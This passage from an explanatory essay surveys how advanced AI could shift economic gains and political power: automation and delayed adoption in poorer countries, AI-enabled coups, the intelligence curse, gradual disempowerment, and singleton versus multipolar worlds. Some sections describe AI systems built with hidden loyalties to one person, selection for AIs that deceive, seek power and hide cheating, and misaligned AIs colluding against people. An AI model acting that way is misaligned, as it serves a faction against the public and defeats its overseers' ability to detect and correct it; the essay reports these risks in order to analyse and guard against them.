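where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Automation raises α. Firms adopt the new technology only if there is enough capital per worker, which in the model's units means that *K*/*L* is above 1. Suppose *K*/*L* is 2 and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output increases by 7%, say from $100 trillion to $107 trillion. Labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, so workers' total income drops from $60 trillion to about $53.6 trillion. A country with a tenth of the world's labour and no capital goes from $6 trillion to $5.36 trillion.

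If capital were more than about six times the break-even level, the extra output would outweigh labour's smaller share and the country would gain. Korinek and Stiglitz add that higher returns encourage people to build up more capital over time, which can push wages back up unless land or minerals run short.

Countries that export natural resources could benefit from such a shortage. But if AI helped factories use much less oil, oil exporters would lose income. Korinek and Stiglitz expect China to be among the winners, because it no longer depends so heavily on cheap labour.

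A government can tax people who gain from automation and compensate those who lose only if both groups live in its country. AI is also harder for poorer countries to copy than many earlier technologies. Korinek and Stiglitz note that private companies hold much of the knowledge and data, whereas public money paid for a larger share of past research. Open-weight models have since made some of that knowledge freely available.

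### What faster adoption would be worth

Income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali in 1800, and is now about 25 times as high. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) uses this comparison to show how much poorer a country can be when new technology reaches it late. Industrial technology did eventually spread to Mali, but Britain's economy kept growing in the meantime.

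The analysis, from an organisation that funds charitable work, assumes that poorer countries adopt AI in production ten years after the leaders. One reason is that automation is less worthwhile where wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year would save $15,000 if it replaced a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but lose $48,000 if it replaced one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. Poorer countries also pay higher interest rates and have less reliable electricity.

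Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, the technical note behind the analysis, turns such disadvantages into a delay:

delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage).

If machines cost ten times as much relative to labour in the poorer country as in the richer one, and their cost halves every three years, the poorer country will adopt them about ten years later. Past delays were similar. Slow adopters got the internet about six years later than fast adopters and mobile phones about eight years later, and then often used them less.

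In the main scenario, AI gradually raises the leaders' annual growth from 2% to 18% over 15 years. Poorer countries get the same increase of 16 percentage points ten years later. After 25 years, their incomes are lower than they would have been without the delay by a factor of

e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5.

Coefficient Giving calculates that adopting AI a year sooner would be worth $42.6 trillion in today's money to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. That is about $7,900 each, or nearly two years of their current average income. The figure compares earlier and later adoption in the same countries, so it does not measure the gap between them and rich countries.

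The result depends heavily on how much work machines can do. If they automate only half the work people now do, growth in the model reaches 7.7% rather than 18%, and the factor of five falls to about 1.8. Many economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth, which would make the effect tiny. Latham-Proença calls the main estimate too fragile to take literally. His model leaves out trade, investment between countries and who owns the machines. If an American company owned every robot in Malawi, Malawi's output could grow rapidly while most of the profit went abroad.

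The gap might close if growth in the leading countries later slowed, because the poorer ones would still be getting their boost and would catch up. If growth stayed at 18% everywhere, the effect of the delay would be permanent, and if growth kept accelerating, the gap would keep widening, as in Davidson's equation. Poorer countries could also grow faster than the leaders by copying ideas, but they would still have to pay for the machines.

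African countries would be in a much stronger position if AI automated office work long before physical work. They have a large and growing number of young workers, and companies with abundant AI would need people to build, repair and carry things. That demand could bring in money for roads, power stations and factories, but only until robots became cheap enough to do the same jobs.

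## How political power is held when rulers need fewer people

Governments depend on taxpayers to fund them, soldiers to defend them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can withhold its help, which gives rulers a reason to share wealth, and sometimes power, with them. If AI and robots could do all this work, that reason would disappear, and ordinary people could lose political influence as well as wages.

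Many people have influence they could lose. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, although almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. No company earns as much as 1% of world output.

### Why elites accepted democracy

The first states appeared about five thousand years ago, and nearly all states were dictatorships until the last two centuries. To explain the shift to democracy, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites resist sharing power because they expect voters to tax them, and give in only when holding on to it by force would lose them even more.

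Suppose an elite has an income of $100 billion a year. Voters would tax away $20 billion of it, while ruling by force would cost $30 billion in soldiers' pay, strikes and lost trade. The elite would keep more money by accepting democracy, but if voters would take $60 billion, it would keep more by using force.

An elite that fears revolt could also offer people money without the vote, but people couldn't make it keep paying once the danger had passed. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote solves this problem because people can use it to claim their share even when revolt is unlikely.

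In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, describes how industrialisation made democracy less threatening to the rich and repression more difficult. Landowners had a lot to fear from voters, because a government can easily divide an estate among the people who farm it. Dividing up a car factory would probably ruin it, and the owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also need educated workers, so they gain from some of the schools their taxes pay for. Meanwhile, workers became harder to control by force. They crowded into cities, where they could organise more easily, mass armies gave many of them weapons, and unrest in one place could disrupt long supply chains.

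Garfinkel expects full automation to undo much of this. Machines could put down protests, and rulers would no longer need the labour of strikers or the service of people who refused conscription. Voters would also have more reason to demand redistribution, since most people might depend on welfare payments while a few lived on investments. In the example above, the cost of force might fall from $30 billion to $5 billion while the cost of democracy rose from $20 billion to $60 billion. Garfinkel compares the period between industrialisation and full automation to a small valley in which democracy can flourish. Von Knebel (2026) likewise argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that modern democracies grew out of unusual conditions that may not last.

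Garfinkel thought there was about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies in a thousand years than today, assuming people and states still exist then. He argued partly that trends lasting a couple of centuries often reverse, as Greek democracy and European witch-hunting did, though he noted that others, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer. A commenter objected that he had not shown how often such trends reverse, and suggested a forecast closer to even odds until somebody had studied the question.

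Garfinkel accepts that theories of democratisation are hard to confirm and that this one leaves out culture. The theory is also better at explaining why elites gave people the vote than how they would take it back. In an existing democracy, elites would have to do that against elected leaders, courts and an army that answers to both.

### Ten supporters or a thousand

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, sets out selectorate theory, which covers both dictators and elected leaders. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. Rulers can reward their coalition with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods, such as roads and courts, which also benefit everyone else.

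Imagine an island of 3,000 people whose ruler has a budget of $30 million a year. Each member of the ruler's coalition will desert unless they get benefits worth $20,000. Public services are worth four times what they cost, so spending $15 million on them gives every resident $20,000 of benefits.

| | Coalition of 10 | Coalition of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of rewarding supporters with cash | $200,000 | $20 million |
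| Cost of rewarding them with public services | $15 million | $15 million |
| Cheaper choice | Cash | Public services |
| Left for the ruler | $29.8 million | $15 million |
| Benefit to each resident outside the coalition | Nothing | $20,000 |

Paying supporters in cash costs the ruler less than providing services if the coalition has fewer than 750 people. If machines took over the work of 990 of the 1,000 supporters, the ruler could pay the other ten in cash and keep an extra $14.8 million. The remaining 2,990 residents would lose services worth almost $60 million.

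Members of a small coalition also have more to lose if the ruler falls. If the next ruler chose supporters at random from all the residents, a current member would have a one-in-three chance of joining a coalition of 1,000, but a one-in-300 chance of joining a coalition of ten. The theory therefore predicts that supporters will be most loyal where rulers need few people and have many to choose from.

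In a democracy, the number of supporters a leader needs depends on the election rules, not on how much labour the government needs. A president who needs half the votes to stay in office still needs them after AI has taken over all the work. That number shrinks only if the president can ignore the election result, which depends on whether soldiers and officials obey a president who does so.

### Who has to obey

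Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. Suppose a leader can seize power only if 1,000 people all obey an illegal order, and each independently has a 99% chance of obeying. The chance that all 1,000 obey is about 0.004%. If the leader needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%.

*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* (2026), an overview posted on LessWrong, describes coups as coordination problems, in which the willingness of soldiers and officials to go along depends on what they expect others to do. Democracies guard against coups through a shared understanding of who the legitimate ruler is, separate bodies that can each block a decision, and the professional standards of soldiers and officials. These protections work only if someone trying to seize power needs many people to cooperate.

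Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove that need. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could have systems built that appeared to serve the public but were secretly loyal to one person. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else at planning and persuasion. The new ruler could then keep the economy running without human workers, so strikes would achieve little. Even the people who helped in the coup would be replaceable, which would reduce the winning coalition to almost nobody.

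This argument depends on whom the AI obeys. Human soldiers each decide whether to follow an order, but copies of one model will probably all obey or all refuse. A model trained to follow the law might be a better safeguard than the soldiers it replaced, while one trained to follow its commander would be no safeguard. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to check their systems for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

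AI could also reduce the number of people needed to watch a population. In its last years, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or about one for every 60 inhabitants. *AI and democracy* (2026), by the economist Lionel Page, gives these figures to show how much labour close surveillance used to require. A government could assign an AI agent to every citizen at a fraction of the cost. Page also cites a study of China, where local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition technology.

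Elected leaders depend on staff too. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations still constrained American presidents each time their powers grew in the past, and that AI removes those constraints. A president cannot personally check the work of a million officials, but could have a million AI agents do it.

### The intelligence curse

People can also lose influence without a coup, if their government keeps its elections and its army but stops needing their taxes. Some governments already get much of their money from oil or minerals, and political scientists call them rentier states. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but in 2024 about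 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day.

One explanation is that a government with oil gains little from educating its people. A new school might raise tax revenue in twenty years, but a new pipeline raises it as soon as oil flows.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to have the same effect. They argue that governments and large companies invest in ordinary people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. Once most revenue comes from AI, spending on education, health or wages would bring in no extra money, a loss of incentive they call the intelligence curse. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no economic reason to fund the schools.

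They think the curse would be stronger than the one that comes with oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them. Saudi Arabia is trying to do so now, while also loosening some of its restrictions on women. Rulers who rely on AI wouldn't have that reason, because AI doesn't run out. Oil states also still need people to manage the industry, run the government and serve in the army, and AI could eventually do all of those jobs.

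Some autocrats with oil wealth have still provided for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, report that deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the wealth. Eibl and Hertog found that autocrats with oil built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt.

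So the second of Drago and Laine's reasons, the threat to a ruler's power, can protect people even when the first no longer does. They doubt that this threat would survive advanced AI. A state with good enough surveillance could find rebels early, and one with armed drones might have little to fear from them. A ruler who bought off a revolt with welfare could also cut the payments once the danger had passed.

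### Norway's exception

Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and remains one of the world's richest and most democratic countries. The state has put its oil income into a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per resident. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden has pointed out that Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

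Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. This share averaged 11.5% in rich countries in 2022, and they expect the intelligence curse to take hold as it approaches the share that rentier states get from resources. But the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, hardly more than Norway gets from oil, so the share alone is a poor guide to how a country treats its people. The quality of the country's institutions when the money arrives seems to matter much more.

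Drago and Laine accept that good government broke the curse in Norway, but they think few other countries could do the same, especially quickly. This matters less for the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, because it had elections and courts long before it had AI. A more serious limitation of the example is that Norway still gets around 70% of its revenue from other sources and still needs its people to work. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large income from something other than labour, but no country has yet tried to remain a democracy when its people's labour was worth almost nothing.

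### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which people lose control even though nobody sets out to take it from them. People influence society openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence it because companies, governments and cultures cannot function without them. For instance, a government that needs healthy workers has a reason to build hospitals even if no voter asks for one.

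AI could gradually weaken both kinds of influence through many small decisions that each look sensible. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so and cut their prices. A ministry lets AI decide on permits because applicants are tired of waiting. Companies that have automated then spend their profits on lobbying against the rules that still require human approval, and on advertising that makes automation seem normal. As the rules loosen, these companies make more money and can lobby harder.

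People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, or use their culture to defend the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the same pressures would affect the economy, culture and the state at once. They also expect that decision-makers who insist on keeping humans involved will lose out to those who don't.

Drago and Laine fear that a few people will own the AI and ignore everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the people at the top could lose control too. A chief executive who overruled the company's AI might lose customers, and the board might soon find a replacement who let the AI decide. Eventually, people might have little influence over the economy or the state, whatever their position.

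The weak point in this argument is the assumption that nobody can opt out of the competition. If a law required every company to have a human approve certain decisions, no company would lose business to a domestic rival by complying. Foreign rivals would still be a problem, and companies might get the law repealed, but voters would probably have years to pass and defend it while they still had most of their present influence.

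Gradual change could also leave a small group in charge. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, warned that an elite could gain effective control of political and economic decisions without deliberately seizing power. Elections might still take place, but elected officials would have few decisions left to make.

### Estimates of the risk

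In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, LessWrong user nonplus (2026) in November put the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that its developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the overall risk from this source is about 11.5%. The risk of AI itself taking control is separate.

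Heads of government are involved in routes that make up more than half of the 23%. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. The company's own government could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Davidson gave a similar reason for doubting that one company could outgrow the world.

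These figures rest almost entirely on judgement. Nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around the results are wide. Small differences in such inputs can change the result a lot. If a route to power has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole route has a 12.5% chance. At 70% per step, it has a 34% chance. The ranking of the routes is more informative than the total because it comes with reasons that others can check, such as how easily a government could stop a company.

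*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much larger group, 272 experts, about the nearer future. The survey took place in late 2025, with three rounds covering 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then change their minds.

Power centralisation ranked fourth for expected severity, with an average of 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. The top three risks, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, all averaged 3.49, so the four were nearly equal. The experts estimated an 18% chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions, with a margin of error from about 12% to 25%, and an 11% chance if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

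Saeri and his co-authors also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The 18% and the 23% measure different things. The Delphi study's definition of power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and it counts any financial loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as the worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert could expect such a loss by 2030 without expecting 25 people ever to rule the world. The study is better evidence of how common concern about concentrated power is among AI experts than of how likely the most extreme concentration is.

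### Institutions that outlast their causes

Institutions can survive long after the conditions that created them have gone. Britain still has a monarchy centuries after its kings stopped leading armies. Drago and Laine accept that culture and government have a lot of inertia, but they think incentives matter more in the long run. They give the example of the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more widely spread. A robot army would again let a small elite dominate, because it wouldn't need large numbers of soldiers.

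The political scientist Adam Przeworski found that no democracy had ever collapsed with an income per person above Argentina's in 1975, roughly $14,000 in today's money. The LessWrong overview *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* suggests that Turkey may now be an exception, but that the pattern generally holds. Full automation would make today's democracies far richer than that. But wealth has not turned the Gulf's oil monarchies into democracies, and it may not protect existing democracies if the protection really came from employers and governments needing educated workers.

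Inertia may only need to preserve voters' power for a while. If they still have it when their labour loses its value, they could use it to secure a share of the new wealth and some control over the AI, which would give them something other than work to bargain with.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, criticises arguments of this kind for treating capital as the only variable. An owner of robots still has to deal with laws, courts, voters and other owners, all of which can change in response to what the owner does. But Krier has also described, with two colleagues, how AI could produce a "Despotic Leviathan", a government too powerful for its society to restrain.

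The sociologist Michael Mann's work supports this criticism. He divided power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. People can convert one kind into another, as when a businessman funds a politician, but the kinds are often surprisingly independent. A senior FBI official may have great political power and still be unable to become very rich or famous. Returns to capital would directly affect only economic power, but AI could affect the other three in other ways. Robots could replace soldiers, and a British government study found AI models more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert human persuaders.

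### Power without work

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive after labour has lost its value. They say real power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production. People who could no longer strike might still be able to cause enough disruption to demand a say in a government's laws and how it shares out resources. Trammell and Patel compare this to how people who once stayed fit through physical work could go to the gym when that work disappeared.

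The ability to cause harm is a poor substitute for the ability to withhold work. Thousands of people must agree to strike, so a strike usually reflects a widely shared grievance. A single person with a dangerous technology can act alone, and might frighten other citizens more than the ruler. Governments would also have good reasons to take such technology away from everyone. Trammell and Patel want people to have enough power to be heard but not enough to devastate the world, and that balance would be hard to keep. Their more practical suggestion is to redistribute capital, not only the income from it, so that many people control part of what the economy needs.

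They also point out that democracies could redistribute wealth more easily after full automation, because high taxes would no longer discourage people from working hard. Garfinkel draws the gloomier conclusion that the rich would have more reason to fear voters, because voters could take more from them with less harm to the economy.

### AI that strengthens citizens

AI can also help people monitor their governments. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched *Operação Serenata de Amor*, a project whose software, Rosie, searches the expenses of members of parliament for suspicious claims and publishes what it finds. Checking every receipt by hand would take an enormous amount of work. Page suggests that citizens could also use AI agents to check what politicians say against the evidence and their past statements.

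He cites an experiment with around 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false. An ordinary internet search helped about as much, so AI had not yet given voters much they lacked. More capable agents could help more, particularly if they followed politics continuously and told their users only when something important had changed.

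Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, find that AI helps authoritarian rulers repress people faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but that it also helps activists organise and has made corruption much harder to hide. Hadshar suggests giving every branch of government access to the best AI, so that a parliament or a court could keep up with a president's advisers.

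For citizens, a lot depends on who controls the agents they use. Page's hopeful scenario requires each agent to serve its user, and competition and openness to limit how far AI companies can slant what agents tell people. If the government could read every conversation with an agent, the same software would report on citizens as the Stasi's informants did. Even an entirely loyal agent can only expose wrongdoing. Rosie can flag a false expense claim, but a voter, a journalist or a prosecutor must still be able to act on it.

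## Whether one authority or many is safer and more stable

A prosecutor can act against a corrupt politician because both live under the same courts. No court has such power over the United States or China, and none would have it over rival superintelligences. A singleton, a world order with one authority at the top, could settle disputes between rivals and ban dangerous technologies, but nobody could remove it if it turned out badly. *Human empowerment in an AI society* points out that people can lose control in either kind of world. A few actors may take power from everyone else, or all the actors may end up in a situation none of them wanted, such as an endless arms race.

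### How the danger grows with the number of actors

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been useful and some harmful, but a future one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom imagines that physicists had found an easy way to make nuclear bombs from ordinary materials. Somebody among billions of people would have used one, and no government could have watched everyone.

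Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no global body can make states cooperate, and at least a few people would cause destruction if they could. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his paper, gives his threshold for devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident it is false. If it is true, he thinks the world would need far stronger policing and global governance.

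Some arithmetic shows why numbers matter. Suppose 1,000 companies, governments and other groups can each cause a catastrophe, and each has a 0.01% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

With only three such actors, it is about 0.03%. Over ten years, the totals are 63% and 0.3%.

The formula assumes that the actors are independent, so one actor's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. If all 1,000 relied on the same AI, and it would fail for all of them or for none, the total risk would be only 0.01% a year. The comparison also assumes that an actor is equally dangerous in either world. But three powers that ruled the world between them would have larger arsenals and more to fight over. If each had a 3.3% chance of causing a catastrophe a year, the three together would be as dangerous as the 1,000.

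The odds can also change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI risk is unlike a throw of dice because it depends on what the builders and their governments do. If better safeguards removed 99% of each actor's risk, the combined risk from 1,000 actors would fall from 9.5% to 0.1% a year.

### Races that leave everyone worse off

Sensible governments can also waste money or go to war without a common authority. Suppose two powers each produce $10 trillion a year and spend $1 trillion of it on weapons aimed at each other. If each spent $100 billion instead, the balance between them would be the same and together they would have $1.8 trillion more for everything else. Neither dares to cut first, because the other could then dominate it. An authority above them could order both to cut at once. The need for such an authority is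 greater if a new weapon gives victory to whoever strikes first, since even a peaceful power might then attack out of fear.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse. A developer that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Hanson's digital minds

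Competition could also take away the gains from abundance. Robin Hanson imagines a world of copied human brains, or "ems", in which a firm can duplicate a trained worker for little more than the cost of hardware and electricity. Suppose running a copy costs $1 an hour and its work sells for $30. The firm earns $29 an hour on each extra copy, so it and its rivals keep adding copies until the price of the work falls to just above $1.

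The economy becomes enormous, but almost all of the gain goes to customers and to the owners of scarce things such as land and energy, rather than to workers. Humans who had only their labour to sell could not live on $1 an hour. Hanson still thinks that most ems would find their lives worth living, and he expects firms to copy the minds that work hardest and enjoy it most.

AI companies have built advanced AI without scanning brains. The wage argument still applies, because it requires only that software can do the work and that competing firms are free to copy it. A singleton could limit the copying, but a country that did so alone might lose its industry to less restrictive countries.

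Redistribution doesn't remove the problem if the population can grow without limit. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, explains that when new minds receive resources from a common pool, those that reproduce most come to dominate. Suppose a government divides $10 billion a year equally among a million digital minds, giving each $10,000. If their number doubles every month, each share falls below $10 after ten months. Making parents provide for their own copies would prevent this.

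Expanding into space would only postpone the problem, as a commenter on the guide pointed out. The volume that settlers can reach grows no faster than the cube of time, so it increases at most eightfold between year 100 and year 200 of the expansion. A population that doubled every year would increase eightfold in three years.

### Selection for selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would act on AI systems as well as living things. Selection happens wherever the members of a population differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more successors than others. AI models meet these conditions because they differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and successful models are copied and imitated more. Hendrycks expects that companies under pressure will favour systems that get results by deceiving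 people, gaining power or ignoring moral limits. He calls such systems selfish because they spread to others' detriment, whether or not they have feelings or intentions.

A small difference in growth rates can decide which AIs end up with most of the resources. For example, selfish AIs might reinvest everything and double their resources every year, while generous AIs give 5% of theirs to humans before reinvesting and so grow only 1.9-fold. If the generous AIs begin with 99% of all resources, the selfish ones overtake them after about 90 years. If each cycle of giving and reinvesting took a month instead of a year, this would take about seven and a half years.

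Developers choose which systems to copy, though, so the process may be more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. Customers don't want an assistant that cheats them, but developers can select only for what they notice, and a system that hides its cheating would look as good as an honest one. Unlike genes, AIs can also plan ahead. Generous AIs might agree to restrain selfish ones, or they might reinvest everything until they were secure and help people later, which would be little use to people who needed food in the meantime.

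### What many powers protect

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds decentralised technology, accepts that a world of many AIs would be prone to dangerous proliferation, takeover attempts and failures to cooperate. But it argues that people have thought much less about the dangers of a single authority.

One risk of a single authority is the lack of a backup. If all critical systems depend on one organisation, an accident there affects everyone, and attackers know what to target. Fewer independent critics would test the organisation's AI, so a deceptive system would be more likely to go undetected. Because the top position would carry so much power, ruthless people would compete hardest for it and might eventually replace good leaders.

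Having several powers also makes mistakes easier to notice. East Germans could compare their lives with those of West Germans, and many tried to leave. Under a single world government, people would have no neighbour to compare it with and nowhere else to go. Separate societies can also live by different values. If 60% of people want one way of life and 40% another, a single rule disappoints at least 40%, while two societies could satisfy nearly everyone who was free to move. A tolerant singleton could allow both ways of life, but its subjects would depend on it remaining tolerant.

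The essay adds that rule by a single authority has historically been accompanied by totalitarianism and even genocide. This is weaker evidence against a single world authority than it sounds, because nobody has ever ruled the whole world. Some of the worst regimes had powerful rivals and partly justified repression by fear of them.

### Defence and the balance of power

In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin tried to answer Bostrom without relying on a world authority. He proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, secure software and tools for checking information. His example was Switzerland, where mountains made defence easy and local self-government survived. If defences stopped 99% of attempts to cause a catastrophe, the total risk from 1,000 actors would again be about 0.1% a year, without anyone having to watch them all.

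Whether defence can get that far ahead is uncertain. Filters and vaccines protect people from a pathogen regardless of who released it. Software is harder to protect, at least until AI helps defenders find nearly all its flaws. Some weapons may have no good defence, and somebody would have to stop people from making those.

In a later essay, from December 2025, Buterin asked why large organisations had not already taken over everything. An organisation with twice the resources can often make more than twice the progress, so a small lead should grow. He answered that large groups of people are hard to coordinate, and that ideas and technology spread to competitors. Automation reduces the coordination problem because machines can replace much of the group, and companies slow the spread of technology when they keep theirs secret. He therefore wants governments to encourage diffusion, for instance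 by limiting contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Wider diffusion gives more people dangerous abilities, so the balance he wants depends on the defences working.

### If the AI itself is misaligned

If an AI with the wrong goals ran a singleton, no one could correct it. With many AIs, the result depends on how much damage one of them can do. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of being misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

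| | One AI in control | Ten AIs of equal power |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if one misaligned AI is enough | 10% | 65% |
| Chance of disaster if it takes a majority | 10% | 0.015% |

Ten AIs are therefore much more dangerous than one if attack is easy, but much safer if the other nine can contain one that goes rogue. Having several AIs also gives developers a chance to learn from an early failure, which is how alignment methods for today's language models have improved.

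The calculation again assumes independence. If all ten AIs come from the same base model or learned from the same flawed data, they may all be misaligned, and the chance of disaster goes back to 10%. AIs from different developers could still share a fault if the developers used similar methods. Misaligned AIs might also cooperate against people, in which case an apparent balance among them would not protect anyone.

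### Whether many powers can stay many

Several powers can coexist if each expects to lose more than it would gain by attacking. Suppose one of them would gain $100 trillion from a successful attack and lose $400 trillion from a failed one. It would gain on average only if its chance of success were above 80%. Nuclear weapons have kept the great powers' chances of success below such thresholds since the 1940s, but AI could raise an attacker's chances by finding hidden submarines or intercepting missiles.

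In 2025 Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed a similar kind of deterrence for AI itself. If one state came close to building AI that could dominate the others, the other states would sabotage the project. Knowing this, no state would try. The threat works only if states can see how far their rivals have got, and an intelligence explosion that happened entirely in software might be hard to see. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that if a rival seems about to take control for good, other powers may attack while they still can.

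Treaties could reduce these fears if each side could check on the others. The Foresight essay describes research on programs that can read one another's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Two such programs can each verify that the other will keep its promise, but people can't inspect one another's minds in this way. A government could still show inspectors one program and run another, so inspectors would also need to know which program was running on its chips.

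Even a good balance of power may not last indefinitely. If it has a 1% chance each year of collapsing into rule by one power, its chance of surviving for 500 years is under 1%. If singletons in turn have a 0.1% chance each year of breaking up, one authority would rule about 91% of the time in the long run. If that chance were also 1%, one authority would rule half the time. Nobody knows the real rates, and better monitoring or defences could lower them.

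### Whether a single authority would last

Past empires broke up because rulers died, officials pursued their own interests, subjects rebelled or neighbours invaded. Bostrom's singleton could, by definition, stop rebellions and invasions. AI officials need not age or quarrel. Software can also preserve a ruler's aims exactly, so a successor need not change them.

Lukas Finnveden and two colleagues concluded in a 2022 analysis that advanced AI could let an institution pursue fixed values for millions of years or longer. Error correction makes this plausible. Suppose a government keeps nine copies of its goals, compares them every year and repairs any that disagree with the majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, a majority would be corrupted in the same year about once in 80 million years. An attack or design fault that hit every copy at once would defeat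 this protection.

Perfect copying also doesn't settle what a goal means in new circumstances, just as courts still disagree about old constitutions whose wording they all accept. A colony 100 light years away would wait 200 years for an answer from headquarters, so it would have to interpret its instructions itself. An institution can also keep its rules while becoming worse at its job. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of the boards that approve research on people, and argues that their remit has gradually expanded at the expense of progress.

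People living under a singleton might therefore have to worry about both decay and lock-in, where a set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to replace. Lock-in could protect something valuable, such as a ban on slavery. But many governments in 1700 would have locked in slavery, and it is hard to be sure that no present practice will look as bad in the future.

### Between one and many

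Most proposals fall between a world government and no central authority. A federation can give one body power over a few shared dangers and leave the rest to its members. That body's inspectors could, for instance, enforce better safeguards on all 1,000 actors in the earlier example. They would need access to the most dangerous laboratories and chips, but no authority over schools or taxes.

Computer security offers a small working model of how authority can be organised. The Foresight essay praises seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) that helped autonomous machines withstand attacks in a test by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Each component gets access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one cannot take over the rest. A single kernel grants and enforces all the permissions, so the design is closer to a minimal central authority than to a world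 without one, although the essay presents it as a success for decentralisation.

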